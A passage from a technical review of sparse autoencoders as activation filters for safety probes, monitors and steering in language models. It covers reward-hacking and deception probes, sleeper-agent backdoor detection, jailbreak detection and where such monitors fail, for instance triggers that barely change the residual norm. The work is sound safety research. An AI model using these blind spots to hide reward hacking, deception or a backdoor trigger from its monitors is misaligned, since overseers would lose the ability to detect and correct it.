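They then removed the 50 features that contributed most to the probe's score. This flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructions but only 2.1% on raw activations. Removing 100 features flipped 4.5% of the predictions on raw activations, and removing more flipped around 2%.

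The flip rates and the margin split are largely the same finding, because subtracting a feature's contribution lowers w·h and w·ĥ by exactly the same amount. Suppose the threshold is zero and the removed features contribute 1.5 to the score. For an input with the average values in the table, the score on the reconstruction then falls from 1.00 to −0.50, which flips the prediction. The score on the raw activation falls from 3.84 to 2.34, which doesn't. The flips still confirm that the split matters for individual predictions.

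This case is good evidence that an existing safety probe can depend mostly on the residual. Putting the SAE in front of this probe without retraining the probe would have removed about three quarters of its margin. Tiwari and colleagues concluded that the SAE was unsuitable for explaining the probe, and they warn readers to check how the margin divides between the SAE's reconstruction and the residual before interpreting feature edits.

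All the flips were changes in the probe's predictions about finished solutions. The experiment did not measure the model's behaviour, so the result does not show what Qwen3-8B uses when it writes code. It also does not show that reward hacking is readable only from the residual, because testing that would require training a new probe on ĥ.

The 3.84 may be an average score rather than the gap between correct and hardcoded solutions, because elsewhere the paper uses "margin" to mean the score w·h. In that case, some of the 2.84 could be a constant that both kinds of solution share, which would not help distinguish them. Repeating the split with class averages would settle this.

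### A truth probe

The main experiment in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and this time recorded the model's own answers, "True" or "False". Their probe is a single direction in layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The table shows how often the model's answers changed.

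| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features important to both the probe and the model | 12.1% |
| The 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

To find the features in the second row, they ranked the dictionary's features twice, once by the overlap between each feature's direction and w, and once by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a small change in the feature. They kept the features near the top of both lists.

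Removing a feature here means subtracting its contribution from h, which leaves the residual in place. The 12.1% therefore came from something the dictionary represents. The dictionary clearly contains SAE features that are useful for influencing these answers, but nobody has shown the same for reward hacking in Qwen3-8B.

The number of answers that features flip doesn't show how much of the signal is in the dictionary. Tiwari and colleagues say that 16 shared features recover two thirds of the effect of removing the whole probe direction, because they flipped 12.1% of answers compared with 18.1%. But a larger set of 54 such features flipped 26.9%, which by the same calculation would put more than 100% of the signal in the dictionary. The 16 features changed the probe's score by only about 5%, so most of their influence on the answers probably came through their components outside the probe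 direction.

The direction of the flips raises another doubt. Before the edit, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements in one run. Removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of causal control, which seems right, but a constant push towards "False" would have a similar effect even if the model didn't use these features to tell true statements from false ones. Replacing each feature's contribution with its average would separate the two explanations.

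The paper also justifies using this SAE by its general reconstruction quality (a mean cosine of 0.89 and a normalised squared error of 0.21). Deshpande's proof shows that such figures can't guarantee that a particular signal survives. A margin split for the truth probe would make the two cases easier to compare.

### One probe, one layer, one dictionary

The two cases differ in model, SAE, task, probe and outcome. We can't tell from them whether SAEs represent truth more easily than reward hacking or whether Gemma Scope suited its task better than Qwen Scope. Hardcoded test answers may be too rare in ordinary text for an SAE to learn, but nobody has tested this explanation.

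*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) compares two directions, both in layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, using the same Goodfire SAE with 65,536 features. One direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones and relates to refusal. The other relates to compliance with a policy that calls for deleting files.

| | Refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along the direction that falls in the residual | 16.4% | 74.6% |
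| Class gap on raw activations, in standard deviations | 13.3 | 22.8 |
| Class gap on reconstructions, in standard deviations | 16.5 | 11.7 |

The same dictionary can represent one direction well and another badly. The 74.6% is a share of variance, and its closeness to the 74% of margin in the Qwen case is a coincidence. Filtering even made the refusal classes easier to separate, presumably because it removed variation within each class, as denoising is meant to do.

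The compliance direction shows why the three claims have to be treated separately. Most of its variance was in the residual, but the reconstruction alone still separated the classes because the gap of 11.7 standard deviations was far larger than a monitor needs. Removing the whole direction from the activations did not change the outcome in any of the 20 trials, so these trials give no evidence that the model was using it.

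These results have large caveats. Each condition used only five distinct prompts, repeated many times, so there was little variation within each class and the gaps are probably inflated. Leong judged the outcome by whether the reply mentioned the deletion tool, so a refusal that named the tool would have counted as no change. The model ran with weights rounded to 8 bits, but the SAE's training data came from a more precise version. The refusal direction survived the rounding, but Leong couldn't rule out an effect on compliance specifically.

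Other results also suggest that coverage depends on the property, and in two cases the dictionary captured much of the signal. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), single SAE features detected several kinds of hidden triggers in four models, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.87, and transferred more reliably than methods based on whole activations. When Moustafa and colleagues trained new deception probes on each test set, using SAE features lowered the probes' scores by at most 0.03.

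*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B had features for refusal but none for confabulation, where a model confidently makes something up. A missing feature doesn't imply that the residual contains the signal, because the model may not represent it at all. A probe on the raw activations can help distinguish a signal the SAE missed from one the model lacks. In the chess research that Shi and colleagues describe, SAEs did worst on strategic concepts that raw probes also did poorly on.

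A single case like the Qwen probe refutes the claim that discarding the residual is always harmless, but it can't show how often harm occurs. Favourable cases are even weaker evidence about safety. If ten randomly chosen safety probes showed no loss, the true rate of losses could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. With one favourable probe, it could be as high as 95%. These limits also assume that the tested probes resemble the ones people will use later, and a result for layer 20 of one model is weak evidence about other layers or a retrained dictionary.

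### The residual as a warning signal

If the residual can contain what the dictionary misses, a monitor could track it directly. The simplest such monitor raises an alarm when the residual e has an unusually large norm. It needs no labelled examples of misbehaviour, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the misbehaviour will look like.

A residual's length doesn't measure its direction, though. In the three-axis example, the length is 0.5 whether the model is deceiving or honest, and only the residual's sign differs. Length also mostly reflects ordinary properties of the text, since Engels and colleagues could predict it well from h with a linear probe.

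Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested a score that combines the size of the residual with how surprising the active features are:

score = ‖e‖² ÷ (typical ‖e‖²) + sum over features of aⱼ × ln((1 − pⱼ) ÷ pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the fraction of training examples on which feature j is active. A feature active on 1% of examples adds 4.6 times its strength to the score, and one active on half of them adds nothing. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, then gave it stories with typos. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing stories with typos from those without.

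| Method | 20% of words with typos | 80% of words with typos |
|---|---|---|
| SAE score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy of predictions | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the training average, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The SAE score was the best of the three, but much of its advantage over Mahalanobis distance disappeared when the change was obvious. The comparison also doesn't separate the residual's contribution from that of the surprising features.

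Unusual inputs are not necessarily dangerous. The average score was 528 on normal stories and 569 when half the words had typos. Shakespeare averaged 600, so a monitor based on this score would rate his writing as more abnormal than badly misspelled text. One threshold passed 97.7% of normal stories and caught 99.8% of those with heavy typos, but if one input in a thousand were abnormal, it would raise about 23 false alarms for each abnormal input it caught.

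Results on actual attacks were weaker. Suresh and colleagues collected 9,938 jailbreak prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, of which 46% succeeded. A classifier distinguished successful from unsuccessful prompts with 67.8% accuracy, using only the number of extra active features. A TopK SAE fixes the number of active features in advance, so more of an unusual activation should end up in the residual. The residual's length may therefore be more informative with a TopK SAE, but Suresh and colleagues didn't test this.

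A backdoor can leave the size of the residual almost unchanged even when its trigger is easy to detect along a single direction. *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) found that reconstruction loss on normal and triggered inputs differed by 0.179 on one set of backdoored models, but by only 0.009 on Anthropic's sleeper agents. On sleeper agents of this kind, MacDiarmid and colleagues' difference of means reached an AUROC above 99%.

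The detector in that paper combined several methods and reached 79% to 86% accuracy on the sleeper agents, but only after its developers narrowed the range of scores they treated as normal from within two standard deviations of the average to within half a standard deviation. If the scores were normally distributed, the narrower range would flag 62% of ordinary inputs, compared with 5% for the wider one.

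The choice of training data may matter more than the threshold. General web text contains plenty of violence, fraud and deception, and if an SAE trained on it has learned features for them, it will reconstruct them with little error, leaving little in the residual to flag. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training an autoencoder only on safe inputs, so that a high reconstruction error suggests an attack. But that autoencoder was built for anomaly detection and works on a short list of safety scores from different layers instead of whole activations, so its success wouldn't show that the residual of an ordinary SAE can also detect attacks.

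Looking at what the residuals have in common is probably more promising than measuring their length. *SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned training examples, reconstructs each example from clean ones of the same class and examines the remainder. It doesn't use an SAE, but as with SAE residuals, a large remainder may come from harmless variation, so the method searches for a shift that many remainders share.

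Suppose residuals have 100 dimensions and vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Their typical length is about 10, give or take 0.7. A hidden trigger that adds 0.5 along one direction makes them only about 0.01 longer, too small a change to detect from length. But averaging 400 triggered residuals reduces the random variation to 0.05 per dimension, making the 0.5 shift ten times as large as the noise. Averaging requires many examples with the same shift, so it suits checks on a dataset or logged conversations better than a decision about a single prompt.

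## Comparison with simpler and other learned filters

Training an SAE takes millions of activations, so it should filter better than a simpler method. The simplest alternative is a dictionary of random directions, which needs no training. If a random dictionary works equally well, the benefit comes from sparse coding in general or from having thousands of features to choose from, not from what the SAE learned.

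### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on the artificial data described earlier, which has 3,200 known directions. Three SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them. A TopK SAE recovered 43%, and 99.9% when every direction was equally common. A BatchTopK SAE, which picks the strongest features across a whole batch of tokens, recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when almost all its directions are wrong.

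Nobody knows the true directions in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder keeps its random initial directions and only the encoder is trained. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, each decoder direction can change, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at least 0.8. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder keeps its random initial weights, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features, trained on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

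| Version | Variance explained | Probe on one feature | Probe on five features | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probe columns give accuracy on tasks such as recognising a person's profession, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing test replaces feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language, and the score averages success at changing the country and preserving the language. In another test, a language model used written descriptions of features to predict when they would fire. Its accuracy was 90% for the full SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

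The paper concludes that the random baselines match trained SAEs, but this depends on choosing the best baseline separately for each test. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. For full replacement, explained variance matters most, and the trained SAE is clearly better on it, leaving out 15% of the variance compared with 21% for the soft-frozen decoder and 43% for the frozen one. Its lead in explained variance was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons across layers, models and designs. Its lead was significant in 21 comparisons for one-feature probes and 20 for editing.

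The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a lot about the data, so it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

The frozen decoder is a flawed control for sparse probes because they read feature strengths, which come from the encoder, and this version's encoder is fully trained. The frozen encoder is a fairer comparison. A probe that reads one feature scores 14 points above chance with the frozen encoder and 22 points above chance with the trained SAE.

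Some of the editing results don't show whether a dictionary is good or useless. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, because it fails completely to change the target fact but perfectly preserves the other one. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including one that explained none of the variance. The results at layer 12 are more informative, and there the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE.

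One possible reply is that SAE features are meaningful only in groups. Korznikov and colleagues anticipated this with the five-feature probes, on which trained SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3% to 8%. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. Their baselines would be a useful control for methods such as SDCV and SAE-RSV. If amplifying features from a frozen dictionary improved steering as much as amplifying features from a trained one, the learned features would not explain the gain.

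### Principal components and conceptors

A principal-component filter keeps the r directions in which activations vary most:

filtered h = μ + VVᵀ(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation and the columns of V are the r directions. This filter is a true projection (around the mean), unlike an SAE. It needs no training beyond estimating a covariance matrix R, which records how much activations vary in each direction and how those variations relate.

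A conceptor replaces the sharp cutoff with gradual shrinkage. As *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* explains, it is the matrix

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and α, the aperture, sets how much the filter lets through. Along a principal direction with variance λ, the conceptor multiplies the activation by

λ ÷ (λ + α⁻²)

A conceptor with α = 1 multiplies directions with variances of 9, 1 and 0.01 by 0.9, 0.5 and about 0.01. A principal-component filter that keeps two directions would multiply them by 1, 1 and 0, deleting the third direction, while the conceptor leaves a faint signal there. A retrained probe could recover that signal with a weight about 100 times larger, although a penalty on large weights would discourage this. The model's later layers can't compensate because their weights are fixed.

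Both filters can suppress a rare signal even when it is strong. Suppose a signal has strength 3 on one activation in 1,000 and is otherwise zero, and nothing else varies along its direction. Its variance is about 0.009, so the conceptor reduces the 3 to about 0.03. An SAE with a direction for this signal could keep nearly all of it, because the encoder chooses features separately for each activation. This is the best theoretical argument for a sparse dictionary, but it applies only if the SAE has learned the direction, and SAEs tend to miss rare features.

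The cleanest comparison between an SAE and principal components comes from *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (Hu, Glatt and Liu, 2026), which studied a neural network that predicts fluid flow around a cylinder. The network's predicted vortices have the right shape but gradually drift out of phase with the real ones. The researchers corrected the timing by rotating pairs of oscillating features, using the same procedure in three representations. The error fell by 26.1% with SAE features, 16.0% with principal components and 4.1% with raw activations.

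Since only the representation changed, this is good evidence that sparse features can be better controls than principal components. However, the SAE had more features than the raw activation has dimensions, which gave the procedure more pairs to choose from. The oscillation also dominates this flow, so the experiment provides little evidence about faint or rare signals. A language model might also behave differently.

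### Conceptors and SAEs in robots

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* compared conceptors with SAE steering in models that control robots. COAST fits one conceptor to activations from successful attempts at a task and another to activations from failures, and combines them:

C(steer) = C(success) AND NOT C(failure)

NOT C means I − C, and A AND B means (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹. If both conceptors give a direction a factor of 0.9, the combined factor is about 0.10. If the success conceptor gives 0.9 and the failure conceptor 0.1, it is about 0.82. The combination thus favours directions that vary a lot in successes and little in failures. While the robot acts, COAST replaces each activation with a blend:

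new h = (1 − β)h + βC(steer)h

With β = 0.3, the two example directions keep 73% and 95% of their strength.

An ordinary steering vector is the difference between the two groups' averages. Fitting this filter does not use that difference, because each conceptor measures variation around its own group's average.

The SAE method trained a separate TopK SAE for each task, selected features that distinguished successes from failures, and added the resulting vector to the activations. Across seven combinations of robot model and benchmark, the success rate rose by an average of about 5 percentage points with an ordinary difference of means, 11 with the SAE vector and 19 with a single conceptor applied throughout. The conceptor raised the success rate more than the SAE vector did in all seven combinations. Its largest gain was on a set of long kitchen tasks, where it added 33 points and the SAE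 vector added 17.

Two choices should have favoured the SAE. The researchers picked its steering strength for each task using the test results, whereas they chose COAST's settings on training attempts. Their rule was also to drop a task from the SAE arm if its SAE explained less than 80% of the variance in held-out activations. This rule may have had little effect, because the results include an SAE score for every task in two of the three benchmarks. It is also a weak safeguard, since an SAE can meet the threshold and still miss whatever separates success from failure.

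The comparison still doesn't show that conceptors are better filters than SAEs. The conceptor rescales the activation, while the SAE method adds a fixed vector, so both the representation and the operation differ. Each SAE was also trained on only about 15 attempts at its task. A fairer test would rescale SAE features the way COAST rescales directions, using an SAE trained on much more data.

### Keeping what later layers respond to

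Principal components and conceptors favour directions with high variance, but a model can ignore a direction that varies a lot and respond strongly to one that varies little. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, therefore select directions by their effect on the final layer. They calculate how a small change in h changes the final activation, and average this over 1,000 short prompts. The result is a matrix J, the averaged Jacobian. A singular value decomposition of J then ranks the directions in h by how strongly the final layer responds to them on average. The filter keeps the top r, called the live directions:

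live h = VVᵀh

The columns of V are now the live directions. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers kept 1,536 of the 2,304 dimensions and dropped the other 768, which they called quiet. They describe this as denoising. They then trained an SAE of their own design on the live part.

To find out how much damage each step does, they ran the model with the projection but no SAE. The table shows the percentage of loss recovered, where 100% means the model predicts text as well as before.

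| Layer and active features | Projection only | Projection, then SAE | Same, with quiet part restored | SAE on whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, 40 features | 95% | 93% | 99% | 98% |
| Layer 12, 80 features | 95% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| Layer 20, 40 features | 92% | 89% | 99% | 97% |
| Layer 20, 80 features | 92% | 90% | 99% | 98% |

The projection alone loses 5 points at layer 12 and 8 at layer 20, and sparse coding loses another 1 to 3. Dropping directions that supposedly matter little therefore causes roughly three quarters of the damage. An SAE of the same design on the whole activation loses only 1 to 3 points in total. Gao and colleagues objected that the "loss recovered" metric makes such damage look small.

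The quiet directions can matter for at least two reasons. The ranking measures the response to a push of fixed size, so a large component along a weak direction can still have a large effect. Averaging can also hide strong effects, since a direction that raises one output in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half has an average effect of zero. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues warn that a quiet direction may matter in specific contexts. This is a serious weakness for safety, because a backdoor direction might affect the output only after its trigger appears. If none of the 1,000 prompts contained the trigger, the filter could classify that direction as quiet and remove it.

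Shaping helped probes that could read only a few coordinates. On eight common datasets, including product reviews and news topics, probes limited to between 1 and 32 coordinates did better on the live part than on the raw activation. On the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, the two were about equal at layer 12, and the live part was slightly better at layer 20. A probe that can read every coordinate doesn't gain this advantage, because the live part contains no information that the raw activation lacks. Combining shaping with the new SAE helped little more.

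### A generative model of activations

Steering can push an activation far from anything the model normally produces, which makes the text repetitive or incoherent. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under mild assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt would produce. Prompts are discrete, so they reach only isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered activation is almost certainly not one of those points.

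Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, try to move steered activations back towards realistic ones. They use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and train it on one billion activations from ordinary web text. After scaling every coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they mix each activation with random noise:

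noisy h = (1 − t)h + t × noise

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network takes noisy h and t as input and learns to predict noise − h, the direction from the clean activation to the noise. Moving in the opposite direction in small steps turns pure noise into a realistic activation.

To steer and filter an activation, the method adds the steering vector, mixes the result with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5), and uses the network to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise blurs unusual details, and the network replaces them with plausible ones. More noise corrects the activation more strongly but preserves less of it. The output is realistic only in a statistical sense, because it will almost certainly miss the isolated points in activation space that prompts can produce.

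The diffusion filter harmed ordinary predictions less than a public SAE did. When Luo and colleagues passed Llama 8B's activations through each filter without steering, the loss rose by 0.051 with the diffusion model and 0.198 with the SAE. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore fell by about 5% and 18%. On the chat version of Llama, which neither filter was trained on, the loss rose by 0.086 and 0.222. However, the diffusion model needs much more computation than the SAE. It has 3.4 billion parameters and runs 20 times per token, which takes roughly eight times as much computation as Llama itself.

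The diffusion filter was also tested on steering along 500 random SAE directions. A language model rated the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the feature's description. With the filter, the text expressed the description better at the same fluency. The filter also improved steering towards three personality traits, including "evil". For that trait, fluency fell to 34 out of 100 at a steering strength of 3 with the filter and 2 without it. The filter helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

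In these steering tests, the SAE only supplied the directions. The diffusion filter improved on unfiltered steering, including steering with SAE features, but the tests did not compare it with using an SAE to filter steered activations. The diffusion filter's lower loss on ordinary text makes it plausible that it would beat an SAE filter there too.

The diffusion model's own neurons are also useful for monitoring. For each of the 113 tasks, Luo and colleagues looked for the single number that best predicted the property. For Llama 8B, the average AUROC was 0.87 with a neuron from the diffusion model, 0.82 with one of Llama's own MLP neurons, 0.77 with a coordinate of the raw activation and 0.76 with an SAE feature. A monitor usually reads many numbers, so these scores measure how neatly each method isolates concepts, not how well a full monitor would work.

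### Whether a diffusion filter erases rare signals

A filter trained to make activations typical could also remove a real signal because it is unusual. Suppose a signal is either absent or present at strength 2, measured in standard deviations of the added noise, and nothing else in the activation reveals it. If the signal is present in one activation in ten, a perfectly trained model using t = 0.5 would restore it about 61% of the time. If it is present in one in 1,000, the model would restore it only about 13% of the time. The model must infer the signal from a noisy value, and when the signal is rare, a high value is more likely to come from the noise. A rare signal of strength 5 would be restored about 90% of the time.

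The filter would also add the signal to activations that lacked it. A perfect model reproduces the signal's normal frequency, so it adds one case for every case it erases. In the example where the signal has strength 2 and occurs in one in 1,000 activations, about 87% of the filtered activations that contain the signal would be ones that originally lacked it. A monitor reading the filtered activations would miss most real cases and raise false alarms, and its result for the same input could change between runs. An SAE can also miss the signal, but its output for a given input is always the same.

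The problem may be smaller in real activations, because other features often indicate whether a signal is present. But the small increase in loss on ordinary text doesn't rule it out, since a signal on one token in 1,000 barely affects the average loss. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses information, and suggest giving the network the clean activation as well as the noisy one. A direct test would be to insert a known rare signal into activations and measure a probe's margin before and after filtering.

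### The dispute over SAE steering

*AxBench* found in 2025 that SAEs steered worse than simple baselines and that prompting worked best. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the requested concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen reported much better results for SAEs on the same benchmark, using Gemma 2 9B. Their title says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but their main result is more modest. On several sets of concepts, SAE steering was about as good as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. It still did worse than prompting. They had changed several things at once:

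| | *AxBench* | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Feature labels | Existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public database | Tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange |
| Steering strength | One value for all features | Chosen separately for each feature |
| SAE | More active features per token | About 10 or 11 active features per token |

To label a feature, they measured how often it fired in each post and looked for the tag, such as "baseball", that best matched this pattern. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts, removed features with little direct effect on the model's output, and tested the 50 best matches from each forum.

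SAEs with more active features steered about equally well, and checking for an effect on the output helped only modestly. The choice of features seems more important, because features selected by the new procedure steered better than random ones even when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels. The new concepts may also have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too.

SAE steering came close to prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap is in fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research. They also found answers that clearly contained the concept but received a 0 for it, so the judge may be too strict.

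The two results are compatible. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for features that matched some tag well and then tested those, so their result shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well. But someone who wants to control a particular behaviour, such as deception, can't switch to a concept that the dictionary represents better. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also restores the unexplained residual after every edit, so its success isn't evidence that discarding the residual is safe.
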